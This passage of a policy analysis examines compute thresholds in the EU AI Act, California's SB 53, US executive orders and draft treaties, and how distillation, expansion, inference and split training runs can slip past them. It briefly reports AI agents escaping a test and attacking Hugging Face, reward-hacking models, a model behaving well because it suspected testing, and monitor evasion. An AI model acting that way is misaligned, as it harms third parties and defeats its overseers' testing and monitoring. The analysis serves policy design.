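In the EU, the company could argue that the Act does not cover a teacher it never released, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. However, the Commission treats a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others. Producing the training data for a commercial model looks like such a process, and the Commission could confirm this by adding it to its list of examples.

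SB 53 deals with the hidden teacher more directly, because it applies to anyone who has trained a model above 10^26 operations, whether or not they released it. Developers above the law's revenue threshold must also assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and send the state summaries of these assessments, by default every three months. The student would not need the report that the law requires before the release of a covered model.

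One of two fixes Pistillo and Villalobos propose is to cover every student model whose teacher model is above the threshold. This works well if the same company trained both, but a developer who learns from another company's model often can't find out how much compute went into it. The rule could also burden small teams, such as the six researchers who built Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, by training it on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Limiting the rule to teachers trained by the same company or its affiliates would spare such projects and still cover students of a hidden teacher.

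The other fix is to lower the threshold tenfold for models made this way, to 10^25 in the US and 10^24 in the EU. Chip time for 10^24 operations costs only about $700,000, by Heim and Koessler's figures. Pistillo and Villalobos expected the change to affect few developers, because fewer than 40 organisations had passed 10^24 by the end of 2024, but that number is out of date. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass even the existing EU threshold within months. A tenfold cut would impose duties meant for the most advanced models on many developers of modest ones.

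### Making a small model larger

In model expansion, developers train a small model, add new parameters to it and continue training the larger version. The larger model learns faster than one that starts from nothing because part of it is already trained.

Pistillo and Villalobos put the savings between 20% and 76%, depending on the method. One method, LiGO, saved 44.7% on the language model BERT-Base but only 22.5% on GPT2-Medium. Another, Mango, saved 76.4% on an image model and 39.2% on BERT-Base. These are small models from 2018 to 2020, with at most a few hundred million parameters, and the savings may not carry over to models near a legal threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos also say the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure such savings.

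If a rule counted the small model's training and the expansion separately, each could stay below the threshold while the sum exceeded it. SB 53 and the EU guidelines both prevent this. SB 53 treats expansion as a material modification of an earlier model, and the EU guidelines include in the total the compute used to produce any weights the developer starts from.

Even when all of its compute is counted, an expanded model will have a lower total than a model of the same quality trained from scratch. If expansion saves 50% of the compute, an expanded model that used 5 × 10^25 operations in total would match one trained from scratch with 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the US threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 operations, or even to 2 × 10^25, and set the EU thresholds a tenth as high.

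But if expansion saves only 20%, a model at 5 × 10^25 matches one that took 6.25 × 10^25 to train from scratch, still well below the ordinary threshold. The lower threshold would penalise a developer for using an efficient method, and the law would need a definition of expansion, which engineers could then design around. Developers find other efficient methods all the time, and a separate threshold for each would soon be unworkable. Reviewing the general threshold regularly makes more sense.

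### Using more computation for each answer

A developer can also train a smaller model and have it do more computation during inference, when someone uses it. The model might produce many answers and select the best, or work through a problem at length before answering. None of the three laws that Pistillo and Villalobos examine counts this computation.

By one estimate, using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference can replace a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. The benefit then levels off, except in mathematics and programming, where 100,000 to a million times the normal amount can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. In one set of mathematics results, ten times as many attempts helped about as much as five times the training compute.

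These estimates come from work published in 2023 and 2024, when developers were only starting to train models to reason at length. Models trained this way probably use extra computation better than models that produce more attempts, so the estimates may be too low. Computation used after training is finished does not count, but the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length does, under both SB 53 and the EU guidelines. The EU guidelines also count inference that a developer uses to generate private training data for a model.

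Pistillo and Villalobos would convert heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, they put normal inference at about 10^11 operations. They treat 1,000 times that much inference as equivalent to a 100-fold increase in training compute, so the model would count as if it had been trained with 10^26 operations.

The proposal describes inference compute as the amount used per request, but a figure of 10^11 operations is about what such a model uses for a single token. An ordinary reply of 1,000 tokens takes around 10^14 operations, so the proposal, read literally, would apply the 100-fold adjustment to ordinary use. A legal text would have to state the normal level per token and set a typical length for an answer.

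Replacing training with inference can also take more compute than it saves if many people use the model. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio associated with the *Chinchilla* study, a model trained with 10^24 operations has about 91 billion parameters, and one trained with 10^26 has about 913 billion. Choosing the smaller model saves 9.9 × 10^25 training operations. But if it uses 1,000 times the normal inference compute, a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.8 × 10^17 operations, compared with 1.8 × 10^15 for the larger model with normal inference. The extra inference cancels the saving after roughly 550 million answers.

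A popular chatbot could reach that number within days, so its developer would gain nothing by avoiding the threshold this way. For a model with a few demanding users, such as a company's own researchers, the saving could last for years. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to whether this gap matters.

The proposed fix would also burden developers who publish their models' weights. They can't control how much computation other people use, so any open model of moderate size might count as a very large one. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that inference is hard to monitor when hundreds of models exceed 10^23 operations. A simpler rule would require developers who are already covered to test their models at the highest-compute setting available to customers. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but SB 53 provides no equivalent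 power.

### Dividing the work among companies

SB 53 has a gap when unrelated companies each do part of a model's training. Its duties apply to a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass 10^26 operations. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25. The resulting model seems to meet the law's definition of a frontier model, but neither company has used more than 10^26 operations itself, so on the most natural reading, nobody has to publish a report on it. The state could argue that the second company used the first one's computing power by building on its weights, but the law's wording only weakly supports that argument.

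Two subsidiaries of the same parent might divide the work in the same way. SB 53 includes affiliates' revenue when determining which developers have the heaviest duties, but its provision on computing power doesn't mention affiliates. The California Legislature could fix this by requiring a developer's total to include computation by its affiliates and anyone working on its behalf. It is harder to write a rule for unrelated companies. If the law attributed all of a model's training compute to the last company that modified it, a small business could become a frontier developer by making a minor change to a large open model.

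The EU's approach is harder to avoid through company structure because it counts compute per model. A company that has another company develop a model for it and puts that model on the market is the provider. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. A company that independently modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant, which the European Commission takes to mean that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

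The one-third rule can leave a model above the 10^25 threshold with nobody responsible for it as a systemic-risk model. For example, if the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations and an independent company adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is only 22% of the original, which is less than a third. The gap is narrow, because a single modification of up to a third can bring the total above 10^25 only if the original took more than 7.5 × 10^24.

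Several companies could go further by modifying a model one after another. If each adds a third to the compute of the model it receives, three of them can take a model from 4.3 × 10^24 operations to just over 10^25. The guidelines don't explain whether compute from successive changes is counted together. Measuring all later modifications together against the first model would close this gap, although the last company would need records from the others.

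A higher threshold means less work for harmless developers. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay outside the provider duties, and says that companies above the threshold need to document only their changes and new training data. Companies that make a large enough modification to a model with systemic risk must still assess and reduce the risks.

If a company modifying a model can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, its threshold becomes a third of a fixed value. For an original without systemic risk, that value is 10^23 operations, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22. That much compute costs only around $23,000 in chip time at Heim and Koessler's rate. The rule could therefore catch small developers, such as a university group, just because the original developer kept its compute secret. Requiring developers to publish the compute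 of any model they release for others to modify would solve this.

### Short numbers and whole numbers

The EU guidelines count all operations equally, however many bits each number uses, so a developer can't lower the total by switching to shorter numbers. This can even be too strict, because if very short numbers make training less accurate, the developer needs more operations for the same result and reaches the threshold with a weaker model.

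The AI Act measures training compute only in floating-point operations, so a developer who trained a model largely with integer (whole-number) arithmetic could argue that most of the work doesn't count. SB 53 covers "integer or floating-point operations". Adding integer operations to the Act would be an easy correction.

A compute total based on hardware records can also be higher than one calculated from the model's design, because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, so the chips perform a third more operations. The guidelines let providers leave out the repeated operations. This is reasonable because they don't improve the model, but an inspector comparing the two totals has to allow for them.

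### Telling avoidance from ordinary engineering

Companies have good commercial reasons to use most of the methods in this section. They distil large models because small ones are cheaper to run, fine-tune them to meet customers' particular needs, and expand them to save money. Using these methods is therefore weak evidence that a company is trying to avoid a law. Still, the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, warns that a threshold gives providers a reason to get below it without making their models any less dangerous.

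Deliberate avoidance is easier to recognise when an arrangement makes sense only because of the threshold. For example, a company might stop a run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and have a new subsidiary continue it, or publish a private dataset just before training on it. Legislators could require developers to add together all training that forms part of a single plan, whoever carries it out. Proving that the plan existed would probably require internal documents or testimony. SB 53 may help, since it protects certain employees who report violations of the law.

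Europe can correct its counting rules faster than California. The Commission can revise its guidelines at any time, and says its list of excluded computation may change with the technology. In California, closing a gap in SB 53's definition of a covered developer requires a new law. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments replaced that power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology.

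## Do total-compute triggers still catch the most capable models?

A fixed total can stop catching the strongest models even if nobody tries to avoid it. Researchers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, so reaching a given capability takes fewer operations each year. If g is the yearly improvement factor, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take this many after t years:

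C(t) = C₀ / g^t

Epoch AI's estimate of software progress, which also set the longest useful training run, is threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold. For a threshold of 10^26, that gives:

| Improvement per year | Operations needed after two years to match a 10^26 model of today | Operations needed today to match a 10^26 model of two years from now | Time until 10^25 operations match a 10^26 model of today |
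|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^26 | 2.1 years |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.3 years |

After two years at the middle rate, a developer could use about a ninth of the operations to match a model that had just reached the threshold. Another developer could stop training just short of 10^26 operations and have a far better model than lawmakers had in mind.

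The American threshold of 10^26 operations dates from October 2023. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations at that time would need about 3.3 × 10^24 in December 2026. The full range of estimated rates gives figures from 4 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^25, which is too wide to base a legal threshold on.

Progress may also have sped up in 2026. OpenAI has published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain find that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Developers can also lower loss by using more operations, and the loss figures don't separate this from the effect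 of g, so g has not necessarily grown sevenfold. METR found no matching acceleration in a broad index of capabilities, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

### The disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its models. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them considerably fewer. Labs usually keep such figures from their competitors, but McCandlish thought the matter had become too important to keep secret, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

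*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, notes that McCandlish confirmed that the low figures include post-training, so they aren't low because the later stages of training were left out. It is less clear whether they include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which the EU guidelines count.

McCandlish's statement covers most released models, but not all. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26, and guesses about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. The statement also leaves out Anthropic's unreleased models. The strongest of these scores 186.3 on the company's own capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model.

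Under SB 53, the threshold's effect depends on whether a duty applies to the company or to a model. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier developer in a way that covers Anthropic after one run above the threshold. But the law requires a published report only for new models that themselves exceed 10^26, so most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not have needed one.

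A company could eventually stop being covered by SB 53, whatever its models could do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on the same day that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. SB 53 would not classify such a company as a frontier developer.

McCandlish also mentioned the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the attack fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. But it is hard to confirm that compute was the reason, because the law also limits reportable incidents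 by the kind of harm involved, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training totals. If the attack didn't meet the harm requirement, a lower compute threshold would not have made it reportable, and California would have to widen its definition of an incident. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

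### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models, and thinks it may affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the lower threshold of 10^25 operations on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that it would impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers that established companies could absorb more easily. The same article puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

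McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakens the comparison with 10^27. That figure may be right for the largest models, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth as much compute. If every leading model used 10^27 operations, the existing threshold would easily catch them all and there would be little reason to lower it.

The objection about cost is stronger, but it depends on who counts as a large developer. Chip time for 10^25 operations costs about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's rate, so the lower threshold would cover many start-ups if it applied to everyone, but hardly any if it were combined with SB 53's $500 million revenue test. The extra burden would then fall mostly on big companies that train medium-sized models, which can afford the paperwork even where their models pose little risk.

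Nobody outside the labs knows exactly how many models the change would affect, because developers keep most compute totals secret. In April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. Counts of models above 10^26 are even less certain now that Anthropic has said outsiders tend to overestimate its figures. Requiring developers to report the total for every model above 10^25, with no other obligations, would give legislators a proper count and create little work for developers.

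The two sides also seem to want different things from a threshold. If it is meant to cover only the few leading developers, it should rise as budgets grow. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that more and more models could cross a fixed line, which would bring in developers the law was not designed for. But if the threshold is meant to cover every model that can do a certain amount of damage, it should fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency has tripled each year, a model trained with 10^25 operations in December 2026 would be more capable than one trained with 10^26 in October 2023, so lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would restore only part of the original coverage.

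Lowering the threshold tenfold wouldn't work for very long either. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, the cut makes up for 2.1 years of progress. A frontier model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations in December 2026 would be above the new threshold, but developers could match it with 10^25 operations about a year and a half later.

The first of the California Department of Technology's annual recommendations is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, but only the legislature can act on it. Lowering the threshold automatically each year would be quicker, but the right schedule is very uncertain because the efficiency estimates imply a cut of between eightfold and 216-fold over three years. Letting an agency adjust the threshold within limits set by law would be safer.

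### Testing capabilities directly

The US government has begun to sort models by what they can do. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to develop classified benchmarks to determine whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". He also asked developers to give the government 30 days to examine such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners.

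The government had already intervened in individual model releases by July. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to restrict the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model, and that OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July. An earlier directive had restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities.

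A capability test has an advantage over a compute total because it doesn't become less effective as algorithms improve. It covers a model that can break into well-defended networks whether training took 10^27 operations or 10^25. It also exempts large models that turn out to be harmless.

The drawback is that testing has to wait until the model exists. A review before release also does nothing about what happens inside the company until then, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an internal environment.

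Secrecy is another drawback. The White House announced its evaluation framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Developers therefore can't work out whether they are covered, and outsiders can't check that the government treats developers alike. The government has good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the general standard, such as what kinds of attack a model must be able to carry out, so the government could publish it.

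The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The focus on cyber capabilities makes overly narrow criteria likely, because a model could be dangerous in biology but unremarkable at hacking. Participation depends on whether the scheme is legally binding, so developers could also decline to take part in a voluntary scheme that used a compute threshold.

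### Limits on pre-training loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on limits of a different kind. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes comparing models by how well they predict text after pre-training. The measure is the average loss per token:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p_i

Here n is the number of tokens in a test text and p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L, so a loss L of 0.70 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

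Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, but doesn't know what they will be. Developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's unreleased November model was already at 0.732. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 after four months. At the earlier rate, reaching those losses would have taken about one and a half to two and a half years.

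Loss solves the efficiency problem for pre-training, because a better algorithm lowers it just as extra compute does. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who considers loss much better than compute alone for this reason. Loss also provides a warning before reinforcement learning begins. However, developers can predict loss only roughly in advance, while they can choose the exact number of operations.

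Loss per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. For example, if two models have the same total loss of 100 on a passage, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 195, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.51. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference. For a fair comparison, the companies would also need to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

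*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to using it as a limit, the most serious being that it does not account for reinforcement learning. The figures below compare OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
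|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. SB 53's compute total is better in this respect because it at least counts reinforcement learning.

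Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to manipulate. A developer can make pre-training choices that worsen the loss without weakening the finished model, and it loses almost nothing by doing so because customers don't pay for low loss. To make a model look weaker on a capability index, a developer must either sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor is more likely to discover the lie. A compute total is harder to manipulate than loss but easier than a capability index. Developers can shift work outside the count, but they would have difficulty hiding a large run from an inspector with access to usage records.

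A limit that applied only to pre-training would also give labs an incentive to train smaller models and make up for it with very intensive reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a single badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores by any means. As evidence, Anthropic published misbehaviour scores (lower is better) for four Claude models post-trained together. The scores fell steadily as model size increased, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

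Kaplan accepts that four models from one company are weak evidence. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of them to suspect that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well partly for that reason. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will also improve, but that helps only if developers are willing to pay for monitors about as strong as the models they watch.

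Anthropic's own proposal combines loss, as an early warning, with capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how far AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to allow. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also supports a pause of some days before a company uses a new internal model for research on AI capabilities. The combination would catch much more than any single number, but it would be hard to turn into a legal trigger because someone would have to decide how to weigh the measures when they conflict, and a company could challenge that decision in court.

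### Rules for large developers

A law can also base coverage on the company, as SB 53 partly does with its revenue test. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and the California Assembly explains that the test was meant to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups.

A revenue test doesn't depend on how efficiently a company trains its models, and accountants already check revenue. But SB 53 applies its revenue test only to companies that have already passed the compute threshold, so it can't catch a large company whose training runs all stay below 10^26 operations. To close that gap, revenue would have to be an alternative to the compute test.

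Revenue alone is a poor measure of risk. A revenue threshold would cover supermarkets and banks but miss a start-up that had raised billions of dollars and sold nothing. SB 53 also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. Spending on AI research and development would be a better measure, because a company has to spend the money before it can produce a leading model. A ballot initiative proposed in California in January 2026 partly took this approach. It would have a new state commission regulate companies that do substantial AI research in California and are above a certain scale, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). A law based on research spending would have to define AI research carefully, because companies could relabel their spending.

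A California state report of November 2026 goes further, recommending baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing at every stage of training and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Rules that apply to every company would leave no threshold to fall below, but they have to be light enough for the smallest company to follow. The report also recommends letting the state cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. Because that cap would limit an activity, it could apply at any level of compute.

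### Do efficiency gains weaken capacity triggers as well?

In one sense, gains in training efficiency weaken capacity triggers as much as total-compute triggers. A cluster at the 2023 order's capacity threshold takes 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then after two years a cluster with a ninth of that capacity, or about 11,200 H100s, could produce an equally capable model in the same time.

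A capacity trigger is still useful for finding the leading companies. Kaplan describes compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as the final run. A cluster at the 2023 threshold can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. Its owner could split these among a dozen runs, each at or just below 10^26, and would still have to report the cluster.

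Efficiency gains matter more for treaties that try to keep unmonitored clusters too small to train a dangerous model. The commenter backslashN raises this problem for Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which developers publish their algorithmic advances and inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

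Nesov is less worried, because the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods developed since then have cut the compute needed to a third, matching it would still take 10^26 operations, or about a year on 8,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find clusters of roughly that size fairly easily. If methods improve threefold in each of the next two years, about 900 H100s would be enough, and they are unsure whether inspectors could find a cluster that small.

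## How can a rule use both triggers and still be checked?

If a rule applies when a company crosses either threshold, each trigger covers some of the other's gaps. If it applies only when a company crosses both, the company can escape it through a gap in either trigger. The table shows the difference using the interim thresholds from the 2023 executive order (10^20 operations per second and 10^26 operations in total), assuming 40% utilisation.

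| Activity | Rule that needs either threshold | Rule that needs both |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100s train a model for 30 days | Applies | Applies |
| 200,000 H100s serve customers and train nothing | Applies | Does not apply |
| 50,000 H100s train a model for 65 days | Applies | Does not apply |
| 50,000 H100s train a model for 30 days | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The order used both kinds of threshold, with separate reporting duties for models and clusters, so crossing either one was enough to require a report. But for foreign customers of American cloud companies, the White House set an interim test that covered a model only if it needed more than 10^26 operations "and is trained on a computing cluster" with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer could therefore escape the test by splitting the run between data centres, or by renting 50,000 H100s for 65 days,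 because that cluster would be below the capacity threshold.

One practical argument for requiring both triggers is that a cloud company knows how large its clusters are but not how much training its customers do on them. Under the interim test, a company with only small clusters never had to ask customers about their training. A drafter could keep that advantage with a much lower capacity threshold, so that cloud companies would only have to question customers who rent enough chips to reach the training-compute threshold in a realistic time.

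The capacity threshold also matters in a rule that needs only one threshold, because the government uses cluster reports to check for developers who don't report a large training run. The two thresholds support each other only if a cluster below the capacity threshold is also too slow to reach the training-compute threshold.

### Matching the two thresholds

The matching capacity follows from the formula for training time. If C is the total-compute threshold, u the utilisation and T the longest run that the drafters consider plausible, the capacity limit is:

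R = C / (u × T)

A one-year training run of 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation requires a cluster with a peak capacity, R, of about 7.9 × 10^17 operations per second, or 800 H100s. A two-year run requires about 400 H100s. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, both figures are ten times as high.

The choice of T depends on how fast AI is improving. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses the same two limits as Parshall, about 4.5 months at present and two years under a treaty. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) assumes a maximum of around 18 months but puts the typical length at about 100 days.

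| Longest plausible run | H100s that reach 10^25 operations in that time |
|---|---|
| 4.5 months | about 2,100 |
| 1 year | about 800 |
| 18 months | about 530 |
| 2 years | about 400 |

A limit based on 4.5 months would be too high, because that figure assumes developers can choose a larger cluster. With a legal cap on speed, the longest useful run is nearly 11 months, so one year is a better starting point for an ordinary law. Two years suits a treaty. The November 2026 US export threshold of about 758 H100s happens to be close to the one-year figure for 10^25 operations.

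Drafters should also assume a skilled developer, because a limit based on average utilisation would not hold back developers who achieve more than that. A developer using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation gets two and a half times as much work from each chip as in the table, so the limits fall to about 320 H100s for one year and 160 for two.

Other proposals also pair thresholds, though the two don't always match. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Three set both kinds of threshold: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The last two would require a licence above one pair of thresholds and ban anything above a higher pair. The table shows how long a cluster exactly at the capacity threshold would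 take to reach the training-compute threshold at 40% utilisation.

| Rule or proposal | Total (operations) | Capacity (operations per second) | Time to reach the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, reporting | 10^26 | 10^20 | 29 days |
| *Keep the Future Human*, licence | 10^25 | 10^18 | 289 days |
| *Keep the Future Human*, ban | 10^27 | 10^20 | 289 days |
| *A Narrow Path*, licence | 10^25 | 10^17 | 7.9 years |
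| *A Narrow Path*, ban | 10^27 | 10^19 | 7.9 years |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, ban | 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) | 5 years |

The order's pair of thresholds left by far the widest gap. Aguirre's figures would cover most runs that make commercial sense today, but not a run stretched over a long period under a treaty. Miotti and colleagues' thresholds leave almost no gap, but they would require a license for every cluster of about 100 H100s or more.

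### How many clusters would the limit cover?

Nobody publishes a count of clusters by number of chips, but counts of data centres by power consumption give a rough idea. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that 1,000 H100s use about 1 megawatt. They cite 2023 estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The limits of 800 and 400 H100s, at about 0.8 and 0.4 megawatts, fall between these two sizes.

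If the number of data centres falls steadily with size between the midpoints of those ranges, about 4,000 were above 0.8 megawatts and 6,500 above 0.4. Most of them probably had few or no AI chips, so owners would probably have had to register far fewer clusters in 2023. These data-centre counts are probably too low because they miss many Chinese and company-owned sites, and more data centres have been built since 2023.

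The supply of chips also limits the number of clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, which would be enough for about 25,000 clusters of 800 chips or about 50,000 clusters of 400. The real numbers must be much lower, because the largest companies keep hundreds of thousands of chips together.

Registering a few thousand clusters would be a light burden if owners only had to report each cluster's location, size and ownership. Inspecting them all would be a much bigger task. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. A regulator could register every cluster above 800 H100s, inspect the largest regularly and check a random sample of the others.

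Halving the limit from 800 to 400 H100s would increase the number of sites by about 60%, by this estimate. That increase seems reasonable for a treaty, where a secret run could defeat the purpose. The one-year figure is probably enough for a domestic law that only requires companies to publish safety information.

### The draft treaty's paired thresholds

Scher and colleagues designed their draft treaty with this match in mind. Under the treaty's assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned total of 10^24 operations, so T = 2 years in the formula.

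Under the draft, every country must list its covered clusters within 120 days, with the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It must update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips stay on the list until inspectors certify their destruction, so an owner can't hide working chips by reporting them as scrap.

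Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations follow a separate procedure. Before a run starts, the country must provide all the training code and data and an estimate of total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. They can then check whether the machines do what the application described. This makes the total much easier to verify than under a law that relies on the developer's own count, but few companies would accept it without a treaty.

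The capacity limit is too high to enforce the lower of these two figures, 10^22 operations. Sixteen H100s can reach it in about a week, so an owner of unmonitored chips could skip the approval procedure without much risk. Stretching that week to two years would require a limit of about a sixth of one H100, which would cover ordinary gaming computers. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because models trained with around 10^22 operations have so far seemed harmless. If that changed, the draft would let its technical body lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change.

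Scher and colleagues also consider introducing the capacity limit in stages. Countries might first declare all data centres with more than 100,000 H100s within ten days, then those with more than 10,000 within the next 30 days, and so on. Inspectors could build up their skills on sites that are easy to find, although owners of smaller clusters would have more time to hide them. Limits on verification also shaped the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground tests because they were hard to detect.

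### Extra terms that close particular gaps

The draft treaty's cap on accelerator memory also makes it harder to train a large model across several small sites. Rahman estimates that it would increase the cost of an unregistered run of 10^25 operations by roughly half. For an equally good model, the developer would need about five times as many sites. Such a run would still be possible, but each additional site requires more purchases and staff, which gives inspectors more to find. The cap would place little burden on others, since a standard server with eight H100s has half as much memory as the 1,280-gigabyte limit.

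*The Closing Window* (2026) also suggests a memory limit as the first response if training across small sites improves. If that isn't enough, governments could lower the maximum size of unmonitored clusters, but this would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive, so a memory limit is worth trying first.

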